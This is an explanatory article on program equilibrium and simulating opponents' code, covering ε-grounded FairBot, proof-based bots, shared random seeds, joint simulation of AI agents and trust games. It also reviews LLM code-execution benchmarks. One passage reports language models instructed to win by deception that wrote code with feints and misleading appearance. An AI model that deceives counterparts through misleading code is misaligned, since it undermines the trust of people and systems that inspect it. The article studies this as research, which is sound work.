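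This can affect FairBot in a real match. Another program in the same paper, CupodTrollBot, defects against one particular program and cooperates with all others. It searches for a proof that its opponent is that program. Against FairBot the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, FairBot must prove that this search fails, and that proof may be longer than FairBot's limit. Duclaux and colleagues couldn't determine whether it fits within the limit. Showing that it does would settle an open question in logic about the length of consistency proofs. Given enough time, though, a run of CupodTrollBot on FairBot would return C.

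### Reading the code with a language model

A language model can give an opinion about any program, including one that never returns. The question is how often the opinion is right.

The model o4-mini scored 88% on the 239 strategies in SPARC, a benchmark that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner published in 2025. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had already removed the comments and given the strategies meaningless class names, to make sure that the models weren't relying on names. When they also scrambled every other name, o4-mini still scored 84%. The models as a group were significantly less accurate on strategies that make random choices.

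The 2026 results are higher on easy cases but uneven. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested whether models could predict the exact output of short Python functions. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on the inputs of a well-known benchmark, but only 80% of the time on slightly changed inputs to the same functions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% on both. In a program game, the opponent's input is a program you have just written, so the score on unfamiliar inputs is the relevant one.

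Longer runs are harder to follow. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests models on 400 cases from contest problems, textbook algorithms and a software library. Each program gets one input that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. In one case, the same loop repeats 5 times or 1,002 times. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 93% of the outputs right for the shorter runs and 77% for the longer ones. With its reasoning set to the minimum, it got 46% and 33%. On one library routine, no model answered more than 6 of 120 questions correctly.

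These figures probably understate how well a current model could predict moves in a program game, because newer models have come out since and C or D is easier to get right than an exact output. But programs that run each other can produce long chains of nested runs even when their source is short, which may make their moves harder to predict. All three benchmarks got their correct answers by running the programs. If q is closed and halts on p within a reasonable time, there seems to be little reason to accept 93% accuracy instead of running q.

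Reading is more useful when the run doesn't end. A good reader should notice that two copying programs will call each other forever. Spiess and colleagues also tested inputs that make a function fail, including cases where it runs past a time limit. GPT-5.2 identified the right kind of failure only 15% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano 72%. The models may have done badly partly because the prompt asked for an output, which encouraged them to make one up, so it makes sense to ask directly whether a run will end.

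Glass avoids the problem by doing without programs. Players submit strategies in ordinary English, and a language model reads both and decides whether one player shares some money with the other or takes it all. One strategy, Mirror, shares exactly when the other strategy would share with it. Two copies of Mirror are in the same position as two copying programs, but the model decides that they share. Three models from two companies agreed with one another on 94% to 98% of 81 such decisions. This measures agreement, not accuracy, because there was no program to run for a correct answer. The model's reading determines the outcome in Glass's game, but in a program game the referee executes the code, so a model that predicts cooperation between two copying programs is wrong.

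An opponent can also write code to mislead a reader. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some language models to win by deception, including in how their code looked. These were the only players whose programs used feints, although they didn't do much better than their opponents. A misleading comment or variable name may fool a model that reads the program, but it has no effect on what the program does when you run it.

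*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines reading and running in a method called Programmatic Iterated Best Response. A language model reads the opponent's code and writes a program to play against it. The two programs then play, and the model revises its program using the payoffs and the results of tests of whether the code runs properly. Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which players on a grid must collect food together.

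The same approach suits a one-shot game in which you can see the opponent's program before you submit yours. A model that reads TitForTatBot, for instance, could devise the program that earns 5 against it, and one run would confirm that TitForTatBot cooperates.

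## The case for running with a random stopping rule

Two copying programs never return an action because each waits for the other. Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot fixes this with one extra line, which makes it cooperate now and then without running the opponent at all:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    action = run opponent on my_source
    return action
```

The programmer chooses ε, a small positive number such as 0.05. The program doesn't need to prove anything or have an opponent whose text matches its own. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements it in five lines of Python.

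### Why two of them halt and cooperate

Let p and q both be ε-grounded FairBots, perhaps in different programming languages. When the referee runs p on q, p returns C immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it runs q on p, which again has probability ε of stopping at once, and so on. Here is a game in which the third program in the chain stops:

```
p(q) starts
    q(p) starts
        p(q) starts and returns C at once
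    q(p) returns C
p(q) returns C
```

The probability of exactly n nested runs is (1−ε)ⁿε. The probability of more than n is (1−ε)ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The mean number of nested runs is (1−ε)/ε, or 19 when ε is 0.05. A chain can be any length, but at that ε only about 0.6% of chains have more than 100 nested runs.

The last program in the chain always returns C, and every program above it copies that action, so the random numbers affect the chain's length but not the move it produces. If p's author runs q on p the day before the game, the run returns C, and q will also play C in the game, probably after a different number of nested runs. One run can therefore give the right answer even for a program that isn't closed, although you would have to read the source to know that the answer never varies.

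Only one of the two programs needs the random stopping rule. If q is a plain copying program, p still has a chance to stop the chain at every second run, and the mean length of the chain roughly doubles, to 38 or 39 nested runs. The two programs can also use different values of ε.

### The likeness to tit for tat

The ε-grounded FairBot works much like tit for tat, but within a single game instead of over many rounds. The program that stops at once is like a player in round one, who has no earlier move to look at. The program that ran it is like a player in round two, and so on up to the last round, which produces the action the referee receives. Oesterheld described this to Filan as "instantaneous tit-for-tat".

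Oesterheld extends the idea to other two-player games. You choose what the program does with probability ε, and how it otherwise responds to the action it sees when it runs the opponent's program. This turns any strategy that looks only at the opponent's last move into a program for the one-shot game, and the program inherits properties of the strategy. For instance, tit for tat loses a little to a player who always defects, because it cooperates in round one. The ε-grounded FairBot loses the same amount to DefectBot, because it cooperates with probability ε.

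A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer:

| ε | Mean nested runs against a copy | Payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Filan found the long chains wasteful, since two copies go back and forth many times and always end up cooperating. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a clever compiler could avoid most of the computation. It would recognise that the opponent is another ε-grounded FairBot, draw the length of the chain directly from its probability distribution, and work out what happens to the first action as it passes back up the chain. Here each program passes the C along unchanged, so the compiler could return C without running anything. This requires some analysis of the opponent's code, but far less than a general search for proofs.

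### Why defecting does not pay

Suppose your opponent submits the ε-grounded FairBot and your program defects against it with probability d. Your program can be as complicated as you like, and may itself run the opponent, as long as it defects with the same probability d in a nested run as in the real game. It does if it gets the same source code and fresh random numbers each time, and has no other way to tell the two situations apart.

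The ε-grounded FairBot defects only if it runs your program and the run returns D, which has probability e = (1−ε)d. Your actual move comes from a separate run, so the two moves are independent. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, your average payoff is

3(1−d)(1−e) + 5d(1−e) + de = 3 + 2d − 3e − de

and substituting (1−ε)d for e gives

3 − (1−3ε)d − (1−ε)d².

If ε is at most 1/3, neither of the two terms after the 3 can raise your payoff, so your best choice is to set d to 0 and get 3. Another ε-grounded FairBot does this, so two of them form a program equilibrium. If ε is larger, defecting some of the time can raise your payoff above 3. At ε = 1/2, a program that defects half the time gets 3.125.

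The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* uses a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, which makes defection less tempting and raises the limit to 2/3.

### How many sampled actions are enough

The ε-grounded FairBot can't reliably predict a randomising opponent's move. If your program defects half the time, the action it returns in the nested run matches its move in the game only half the time. The FairBot therefore sometimes defects when you cooperate and sometimes cooperates when you defect. At ε = 0.05, your average payoff is still only 2.34. A single sampled action is enough to make the FairBot defect more often the more often your program does, so it doesn't have to detect the particular games in which you defect.

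So one run may be enough to make cooperation worthwhile even though it isn't enough to predict the move. This requirement is weaker, but it isn't met in every game, such as a trust game from Cooper and colleagues. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 can be greedy and keep it all, or be fair and return $4, keeping $2.

Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's program once and sends the money only if the run returns "fair". If player 2's program is greedy with probability d, player 2 earns on average

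(1−d)(2+4d) = 2 + 2d − 4d².

This is $2.25 at d = 1/4, so being greedy a quarter of the time beats being fair. But if player 1's program runs the other program twice, with separate random numbers, and sends only if both runs return "fair", player 2 earns

(1−d)²(2+4d) = 2 − 6d² + 4d³,

which is never more than 2. A program that is always fair is then player 2's best choice.

The difference arises when d is small. Player 2 gains an extra $4 from greed with probability d, or 4d on average. A single run makes player 1 keep the money with probability d, which costs player 2 about 2d. With two runs, player 2 loses about 4d, which is enough to cancel the gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who defects with a small probability d gains about 2d and loses about 3d(1−ε), so one run is enough.

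Player 1's program can run player 2's program a second time only because player 2's program doesn't run anything in return. Two ε-grounded programs that each ran the other twice would have the same problem as programs with more than one opponent.

### Meeting a program that searches for proofs

Someone who prefers running programs may face someone who prefers proofs, and ideally their programs would still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that the ε-grounded FairBot, which runs programs, and the Löbian FairBot, which uses proofs, cooperate with each other.

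The argument is the same as for the copying program, because the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates whenever the Löbian FairBot does. But the Löbian FairBot now has to prove something about a program that makes random choices, so the note treats those choices as a string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately when the first three bits are all 0. The proof then has two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and all other strings, and the program cooperates in both.

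The note describes two more programs that rely on proofs. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. When the opponent is the ε-grounded FairBot, this follows directly from the opponent's source, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

The other is PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so that it can exploit programs that cooperate with everyone. The ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The note therefore relaxes the test to require only proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1−ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. Whoever writes a PrudentBot must therefore anticipate randomising opponents.

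These results assume that the programs can search through proofs of any length. A Löbian FairBot on a real computer would need a search limit high enough to reach the proof. Still, these results are better than those of the exact-copy program, which defects against all of these programs.

### Three players

With three players, the obvious extension is a program that cooperates at once with probability ε, and otherwise runs both of the others and cooperates if both do. Each run starts an average of 2(1−ε) new runs. When ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the average number of runs grows at each level. At ε = 0.05 it grows by a factor of 1.9 per level and reaches about 600 at the tenth.

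Cooper and colleagues calculate the chance that such a program ever returns an action. Let f(t) be the probability that the nesting goes no deeper than t levels. Then f(0) = ε, and

f(t) = ε + (1−ε)f(t−1)²,

because either the program stops at once or both of the runs it starts must finish within t−1 levels. If ε is below 1/2, f(t) never rises above ε/(1−ε). At ε = 0.05 that is about 5%, so in the other 95% of cases the program runs forever. Raising ε above 1/2 would end the chains, but the program would then cooperate more than half the time without looking at anybody.

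Sometimes a program needs to run only one opponent, chosen at random. For example, in one three-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2 points instead. If one player defects with probability q, the other two programs each defect with probability q(1−ε)/(1+ε). On average, the defector gains q points but loses 2q(1−ε)/(1+ε) because the others cooperate less often. Defecting therefore gives no advantage if ε is at most 1/3.

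This works because the punishment falls on everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. In another game from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give all three players 3 points or keep 8. Player 1 can punish one of them by taking 3 points from that player and giving them to the other. If player 1's program runs player 2's program and gets a defection, player 1 doesn't know whether player 2 defected first or was only responding to a defection by player 3. If player 1 punishes the wrong player, the 3 points go to the one who defected first.

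### Passing on the random numbers

In the repair by Cooper and colleagues, each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and makes all its random choices by reading from the list. When a program runs another program, it supplies the list that the other program will read.

```
GeneralisedBot(others, numbers):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
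        run every program, including this one, on the list
            without its first T + 1 − t numbers
        record the actions as round t
    return the action that my policy gives after these T rounds
```

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so T is 3. The program first runs every player's program on the part of the list starting at 0.02. That number is below ε, so those programs act as if it were round one. The original program then runs them on the part starting at 0.88 for round two and the part starting at 0.31 for round three. Finally, it chooses its own action for round four based on all the players' actions in those three rounds.

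Each nested run has a shorter list of numbers to get through before it stops, so the nesting is never more than T levels deep. All the programs in a round stop together, however many there are. A program can't determine how many numbers are missing from the front of its list, so it can't distinguish the real game from a nested run. Players in a repeated game that may end after any round are in a similar position.

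The program now has access to the whole history, so it can use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. The original ε-grounded FairBot couldn't use this strategy because it had access to only one earlier move. The new program can also identify who defected first, which solves the problem with players 2 and 3. Player 1 punishes the first defector, and the remaining player defects too. A player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1−ε), so defecting is a net loss when ε is below 1/6.

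These programs halt against one another with probability 1, even if they use different values of ε. They also halt against many other kinds of programs. The main conditions are that the other program doesn't run itself, starts a finite number of runs, and removes at most a fixed number of entries from the list it received before passing it on.

These programs can be extremely slow. With three players, a program for which T is 10 sets off 4¹⁰ − 1 runs, or more than a million. If at least two of the players choose an ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs are certain to stop. But nearly all of these runs are repeats, since each round needs only three different runs, one per player, or 30 for T = 10. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected running time is finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε, as long as the policies are quick to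 compute.

### What shared random numbers make possible

The programs do best if the referee gives all of them the same list, because they then replay the same imaginary repeated game with the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. It covers any payoffs that the players could reach on average, including by coordinating their random choices, and that give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff. Some set of these programs reaches those payoffs in equilibrium when ε is small enough. This requires the programs to also detect and punish a player who uses private random numbers.

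The theorem covers about as much as Tennenholtz's did for exact copies, but the programs respond to what their opponents do rather than to how their code looks. The players still have to agree on a shared source of random numbers and on how to turn it into numbers between 0 and 1. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources and that neither choice is obvious. Oesterheld accepted that this is a disadvantage compared with the original ε-grounded FairBot, which needs no such agreement. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but they no longer match a repeated game as neatly.

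Cooper and colleagues suggest that players could create the shared list themselves. Each player puts a random string of bits in their program, and the programs combine all the strings into one seed from which they generate the list. As long as one player chooses their string uniformly at random, nobody else can influence the result. However, a finite seed can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a highest possible round. A program that detected it was in that round could rule out being in a nested run and safely defect. Finding the highest round means checking an enormous number of seeds, which Cooper and colleagues hope would take too much computation.

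They also compare their method with DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 method, which uses a shared device to make all the programs stop at the same depth. Programs in the 2023 method return the probabilities with which they will act, so one run of each opponent reveals its whole strategy and there is less need to look back over many rounds.

### The three pirates

If every program has its own private list, it has to pass that list to the runs it starts, and each program replays a different imaginary game. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a fair split and everyone gets 9 after fees.

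These are the payoffs to pirate 1 that matter here:

| Pirates 2 and 3 | Pirate 1 cooperates | Pirate 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 | 14 |
| One hires a lawyer, one cooperates | 10 | 14 |
| Both hire lawyers | 9 | 9 |
| One defects, one cooperates | 0 | 14 |
| Both defect | 0 | 14 |

It takes two lawyers to stop pirate 1 from profiting by defecting. With a shared list, pirates 2 and 3 see the same defection and both hire lawyers, so pirate 1 doesn't profit.

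With private lists, pirate 1 can submit a program that finds the first number below ε in its list and defects if the next number is below 3/4. Removing numbers from the front of the list doesn't change which number the program compares with 3/4. So in pirate 2's imaginary game, pirate 1 defects either in every round or in none, and the same is true in pirate 3's. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of whether pirate 1 really defects.

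Suppose pirate 1 defects, and the other two pirates each hire lawyers if they detect it. Both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 with probability 3/4 and 10 with probability 1/4, which averages 13. Pirate 1's overall average is 10.75, or about 10.66 if the other two punish by defecting instead. Both averages are more than the 10 pirate 1 gets from cooperating, so these programs can't keep all three pirates cooperating.

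Oesterheld described the same failure to Filan from the punishers' side. You imagine a game in which you and your partner catch a defector and punish them together, but your partner imagines one in which everyone cooperates, so you punish alone in the real game.

No cleverer choice of runs can fix this. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use their opponents only by running them, and that don't loop forever as a punishment. In these programs, the depth of the nested runs acts like a round number. A program can choose to defect only at high depths, and the others detect this only when they go deeper still. Let d be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. If that program defects from depth d on, pirate 2's program must reach at least depth d + 1 with probability at least 3/4 to deter it. But then pirate 2 could defect from depth d + 1,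 and to deter that, pirate 1's program would have to reach at least depth d + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the definition of d.

Exact-copy programs avoid this problem. Each pirate's program can check that the other two texts match its own, so both of the others will detect it if pirate 1 submits anything else. In some games, then, comparing source code can support an outcome that running it can't, unless the programs share random numbers. Private lists of random numbers are still enough if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the game where player 1 punishes whoever defected first, because correlation between the players' random choices then doesn't affect average payoffs.

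### Running both players together

Another way to give all the players the same history is to let them all watch a joint simulation of themselves. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that obtains the source code of two AI agents, runs them against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and shows the result on a screen. The real agents watch and then choose their actions.

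A single run of this kind doesn't help. The agents on the screen have no screen, so an agent that sees one knows that it is real and that its opponent will never see what it does. Both agents therefore defect, whatever the run showed. The simulated agents had a different input from the real ones, so their moves aren't a reliable guide to the real moves.

Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the agents inside each run a device too. To stop the nesting from going on forever, the device has a small chance, say 1%, of not starting a run. An agent may have to act at once, or it may first see a series of nested games, but it can't tell whether it is real in either case. Only the real agents' actions count towards the payoffs.

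Suppose both agents use grim trigger, and no defection has appeared on the screen. An agent that cooperates can expect 3. If it defects, there is a 1% chance that it is in the real game and gets 5. There is a 99% chance that it is in a nested run, where the agents above see the defection, both defect in the real game, and it gets 1. Defecting therefore yields 1.04 on average, so the agent should cooperate.

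The deepest run corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real game corresponds to the last. The paper proves that this setup is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less, so the folk theorem for repeated games carries over to any number of players. Cooper and colleagues say that their programs with shared random numbers achieve, very roughly, the same effect without a central device.

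Like other folk theorems, this one allows bad outcomes. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one agent could use grim trigger to extort another, for example by demanding to defect unpunished whenever the number of nested runs is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect these outcomes to matter less in practice, because all players must agree to use the device, and a player who expects to lose from it can refuse.

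## When the opponent acts at random

The ε-grounded FairBot uses random numbers only to end a chain of runs, so two copies of it always return C. Other programs use random numbers to choose the move itself, as in this example:

```
MostlyCooperates(opponent):
    r = next random number between 0 and 1
    if r is below 0.05: return D
    otherwise:          return C
```

If you run this program on yours, you will probably get C. If it draws a new number in the game, it still has a 5% chance of defecting, whatever your run returned. In general, if a program defects with probability d and draws afresh each time, its moves in the run and the game match with probability d² + (1−d)². That is 90.5% when d is 5%, 72% when d is 1/6, and 50% when d is 1/2.

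### Where the random numbers come from

Most programs get their random numbers from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Python's *random* documentation describes the default generator as completely deterministic. According to Python's *PEP 504*, a proposal to change that default, you can replay a random scenario by supplying the same seed or restoring a saved state.

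If you know the seed, one run still reveals the opponent's move. The random numbers are then another input, as they are for Cooper and colleagues, and you can give the program the same ones it will get in the game.

Your run also needs to start from the same place in the random sequence as the referee's. With the seed 42, Python's first two numbers are about 0.639 and 0.025, so MostlyCooperates returns C on the first draw and D on the second. Suppose the referee plays the whole game in one Python process with this seed, and your program runs MostlyCooperates before the referee does. Python's ordinary random functions share one hidden generator, so your run uses 0.639 and returns C, while the referee's run gets 0.025 and returns D. Your program can prevent this by saving the generator's state before the run and restoring it afterwards.

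You can't replay the opponent's draw if the seed is hidden or if the generator has no seed, as with Python's SystemRandom, which takes its numbers from the operating system. Each run of the opponent is then a new sample, and more runs only improve your estimate of d.

A player may also randomise before submitting a program, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between CooperateBot and DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues allow for this with their "mixed program equilibrium", in which players choose their programs at random and nobody can gain on average by choosing differently. The coin has already been tossed by the time you have the submitted text, so one run of that text reveals the move. The same is true if a programmer picks a seed at random and writes it into the source.

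### Rock-paper-scissors

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play against Alice. He may send Uniform-bot, which picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3, or choose at random between Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, which can each play only one action.

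| Bob's robot | What one run shows | Alice's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-bot with a known seed | The robot's move in the game | 100% |
| Uniform-bot with a hidden seed | One random sample | 1/3 |
| Rock-bot, Paper-bot or Scissors-bot, chosen before submission | The robot's move in the game | 100% |

In all three rows, an outside observer would see Bob play each action a third of the time. How well Alice can do depends on whether Bob's side has already made the random choice, or made it repeatable, by the time she runs the robot.

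Pure-strategy simulation reveals the action a randomising opponent will take, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probability of each action. Against Uniform-bot, Alice learns from mixed-strategy simulation that each action has probability 1/3, which doesn't help her. She could closely estimate the same probabilities from a million runs with a hidden seed.

### How many runs are needed for an estimate

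In the prisoner's dilemma the probabilities are more useful, because you may be willing to accept a small risk of defection. An opponent that defects with probability d gets through n independent runs without defecting with probability

(1−d)ⁿ.

To rule out a given d at 95% confidence, you need enough clean runs to bring this below 5%:

| Defection probability to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
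| 50% or more | 5 |
| One in six or more | 17 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

Suppose the opponent defects with probability d on each run, independently of the others. For small d, it takes roughly 3/d runs, all cooperative, to rule out a defection rate of d or higher with 95% confidence. A single cooperative run rules out only opponents that defect at least 95% of the time.

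The 95% figure means that an opponent that defects at least 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 runs. The chance that an opponent that passed is safe also depends on what kinds of programs people submit, so it may not be 95%. Each run must also use fresh random numbers, because restarting the opponent from the same seed repeats the same draw.

Requiring clean runs also rejects many acceptable opponents. Suppose you would accept any opponent that defects less than one time in six, so you require 17 clean runs. An opponent that defects 10% of the time fails that test 83% of the time. You could allow some defections and estimate d instead, but telling a 15% defector from a one-in-six defector takes well over a thousand runs.

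Reading the source can be much quicker. The 0.05 is written in MostlyCooperates's code, and you learn more from reading it than from 59 runs. Running the program is more useful when the probability comes from a long calculation that nobody can follow. You can't learn from either method whether MostlyCooperates will defect in your particular game.

### A trust game in which Alice can learn the exact move

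Knowing the probabilities precisely may still not be enough to make cooperation possible. Kovařík and colleagues' main example in 2024 is a trust game in which Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she lends it $100,000, it can make a profit of $40,000. The robot can cooperate and split the profit, or defect and keep her money. Alice can also walk out. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

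| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't examine the robot, Bob does best to have it defect whenever she trusts it. Alice expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot will do. It would be nice if she always paid and the robot always cooperated, giving her $18,000 and Bob $20,000. But if the robot always cooperates, Alice can save $2,000 by trusting it without looking. And if she never looks, Bob will send a robot that defects.

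In the equilibrium with trust, both of them therefore randomise. Let d be the probability that Bob sends a defecting robot. Alice's average payoffs are

- trusting without looking: 20(1−d) − 100d
- paying to look, then trusting only a cooperating robot: 20(1−d) − 2

When d, the chance that Bob's robot defects, is 2%, Alice expects the same payoff whether she looks or trusts without looking. Bob gets $20,000 from a cooperating robot whether or not Alice looks, and $100,000 from a defecting robot only when she doesn't. He therefore does equally well with either robot if she trusts without looking one time in five. With these probabilities, Alice averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000, much more than either would get if she walked out.

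Kovařík and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023, in a similar game with higher profits and a $7,000 cost of looking. There the robot's owner defects 7% of the time, and Alice looks five times out of six. They proved that cheap enough pure-strategy simulation makes a better outcome for both players possible in a whole class of games where the only obstacle is a lack of trust. (The proof assumes that Alice never has two equally good replies between which Bob would care.)

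If the cost of looking falls from $2,000 to $1,000, Bob's defection rate falls from 2% to 1%. Alice still looks four times out of five, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent and his payoffs haven't changed.

Being able to look doesn't guarantee trust. If Alice is sure the robot will defect, she has no reason to pay $2,000 to confirm it, so she walks out. This remains an equilibrium at any positive cost of looking.

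### What happens if Alice learns only the probabilities

The 2023 paper assumes that simulation predicts the outcome of any random choice the robot makes. This assumption is reasonable for a closed robot or one with a known seed. If the robot's seed is hidden, Alice can learn at most its probability of cooperating.

Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He can replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice looks, she will still trust it, because doing so earns her $18,800 on average. Bob's average rises from $20,000 to $20,800. The same reasoning applies to 98%, 97% and so on.

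At 85%, trusting the robot earns Alice $2,000 on average, just enough to cover the cost of looking. One might expect Bob to stop there, but by the time Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent the $2,000 and can't get it back. She will trust any robot that gives her a positive average from that point on. If the robot cooperates with probability x, this means that

20x − 100(1−x) > 0,

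so x must be above 100/120, or 83.3%. Bob therefore lowers the rate almost to 83.3%, where he would get about $33,300 on average if Alice trusted the robot.

Trusting a robot that cooperates 83.4% of the time earns Alice an average of $80. If the robot always defects, she walks out and gets nothing. Looking costs $2,000 in both cases, so it is never worthwhile. Alice is left with the same choice as in the original game, to trust the robot blindly or walk out, and that game's only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

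More samples can't solve this problem, because Alice already knows the robot's exact probability of defecting in this example. She would know less if she had to estimate it. If each run cost $2,000, the 17 runs without a defection needed to rule out a defection rate of one in six would cost $34,000, more than she could earn from the investment.

The 2024 paper proves that mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the robot sees Alice's action before choosing its own. The proof assumes that the robot never picks a reply when another would be better for both. The trust game is equivalent to a game of this kind, because the robot's choice matters only if Alice has trusted it. Bob can make his robot respond harshly to every action except one, so that Alice prefers that action. He can then reduce her payoff from that action to what she could have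 guaranteed herself anyway, so she has no reason to give up any payoff to simulate the robot.

Economists had already found that a small cost of looking can remove the value of commitment. Morgan and Vardy (2013) studied games in which one player commits to an action and the other must pay to see it. In many standard cases, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could see the commitment. Their examples include firms that choose how much to produce and can change their output slightly, much as Bob can slightly change how often his robot cooperates, which may be why the results are so similar. Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment becomes valuable again if the players are not perfectly rational.

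Having a hidden seed costs Bob the $20,000 he could average in the trust game if Alice could learn the exact move, though he needs one in rock-paper-scissors to avoid losing every game. A referee could help both players in the trust game by banning random numbers or by publishing the seed before Alice looks. Bob could still choose between robots at random, but one run would then show what the chosen robot would do.

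### Games in which the probabilities are enough

Kovařík and colleagues also proved that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation helps both players in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so a fast test that works for every game is unlikely to exist. They identified some kinds of games in which it helps.

In one of these, Alice can also trust the robot partially, for example by registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. The robot can't tell how far she trusts it. With partial trust, Alice and Bob each earn $10,000 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses $25,000 and Bob gains $25,000. Full trust and walking out pay the same as in the original game.

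Bob can again lower the robot's cooperation rate from 100%, but now he has a reason to stop sooner. Full and partial trust are equally good for Alice at a rate of 75/85, or 88.2%. Below that, she switches to partial trust, and Bob's average drops from about $29,400 to less than half that. At 88.2%, Alice earns about $5,900 before paying for the look, so the look can be worth $2,000.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice looks about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without looking. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Alice earns much less than she would in the original trust game if she could learn the exact move, but both players earn more than they would if she walked out.

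Partial trust helps because it offers a better ratio of gain to loss. Alice risks $25,000 to make $10,000, instead of $100,000 to make $20,000. Lending half the money on the original terms would halve both the gain and the loss and give Bob no new reason to keep his robot cooperative.

Simulation can also help when players must both coordinate and trust each other. In another of the paper's games, Alice and Bob each choose one of two projects or opt out. A player who opts out gets 1. If Alice and Bob choose different projects, both get 0. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game in which walking out is terrible for Bob. Without simulation, both opt out.

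The two players prefer different projects. In the new equilibrium, Bob usually chooses the one Alice prefers, but sometimes chooses his own favourite. Looking at the robot now tells Alice which project to join, which makes looking worthwhile even though it does little to make the robot more trustworthy. If looking reduces Alice's payoff by 1, Bob chooses his own favourite one time in nine, and the average payoffs are about 8.9 for Alice and 21.7 for Bob. Kovařík and colleagues warn that this equilibrium is unstable. If Bob chose his own favourite slightly too often, Alice would look every time. Bob would then always choose his favourite, Alice would learn nothing by looking, and both would eventually opt out.

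When Bob has something to keep private, both players do better if Alice learns only the probabilities. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice invites Bob to join a startup that would earn each of them 100. Bob then protects his share with a random four-letter password. If Alice guesses it, she gets 200 and Bob gets −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and gets −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, she normally wouldn't try. But if she could run Bob with the right seed using little computation, she would learn the password and steal the money, so Bob would refuse to join.

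With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only that Bob picks the password at random. In 2024, Kovařík and colleagues added a similar password to the partial-trust game and showed that mixed-strategy simulation can then help both players, while pure-strategy simulation doesn't. A hidden seed can therefore give a player reason to trust or distrust the other.

### If Alice doesn't have to choose the best reply

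All of these equilibria assume that, once Alice has looked, she chooses the reply with the highest payoff for her. If two replies are equally good for her, the 2024 paper has her choose the one Bob prefers. This tie-breaking rule isn't very important, because Bob can avoid a tie by making his robot slightly more cooperative. The assumption that Alice always chooses the best reply matters much more, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that it limits the results.

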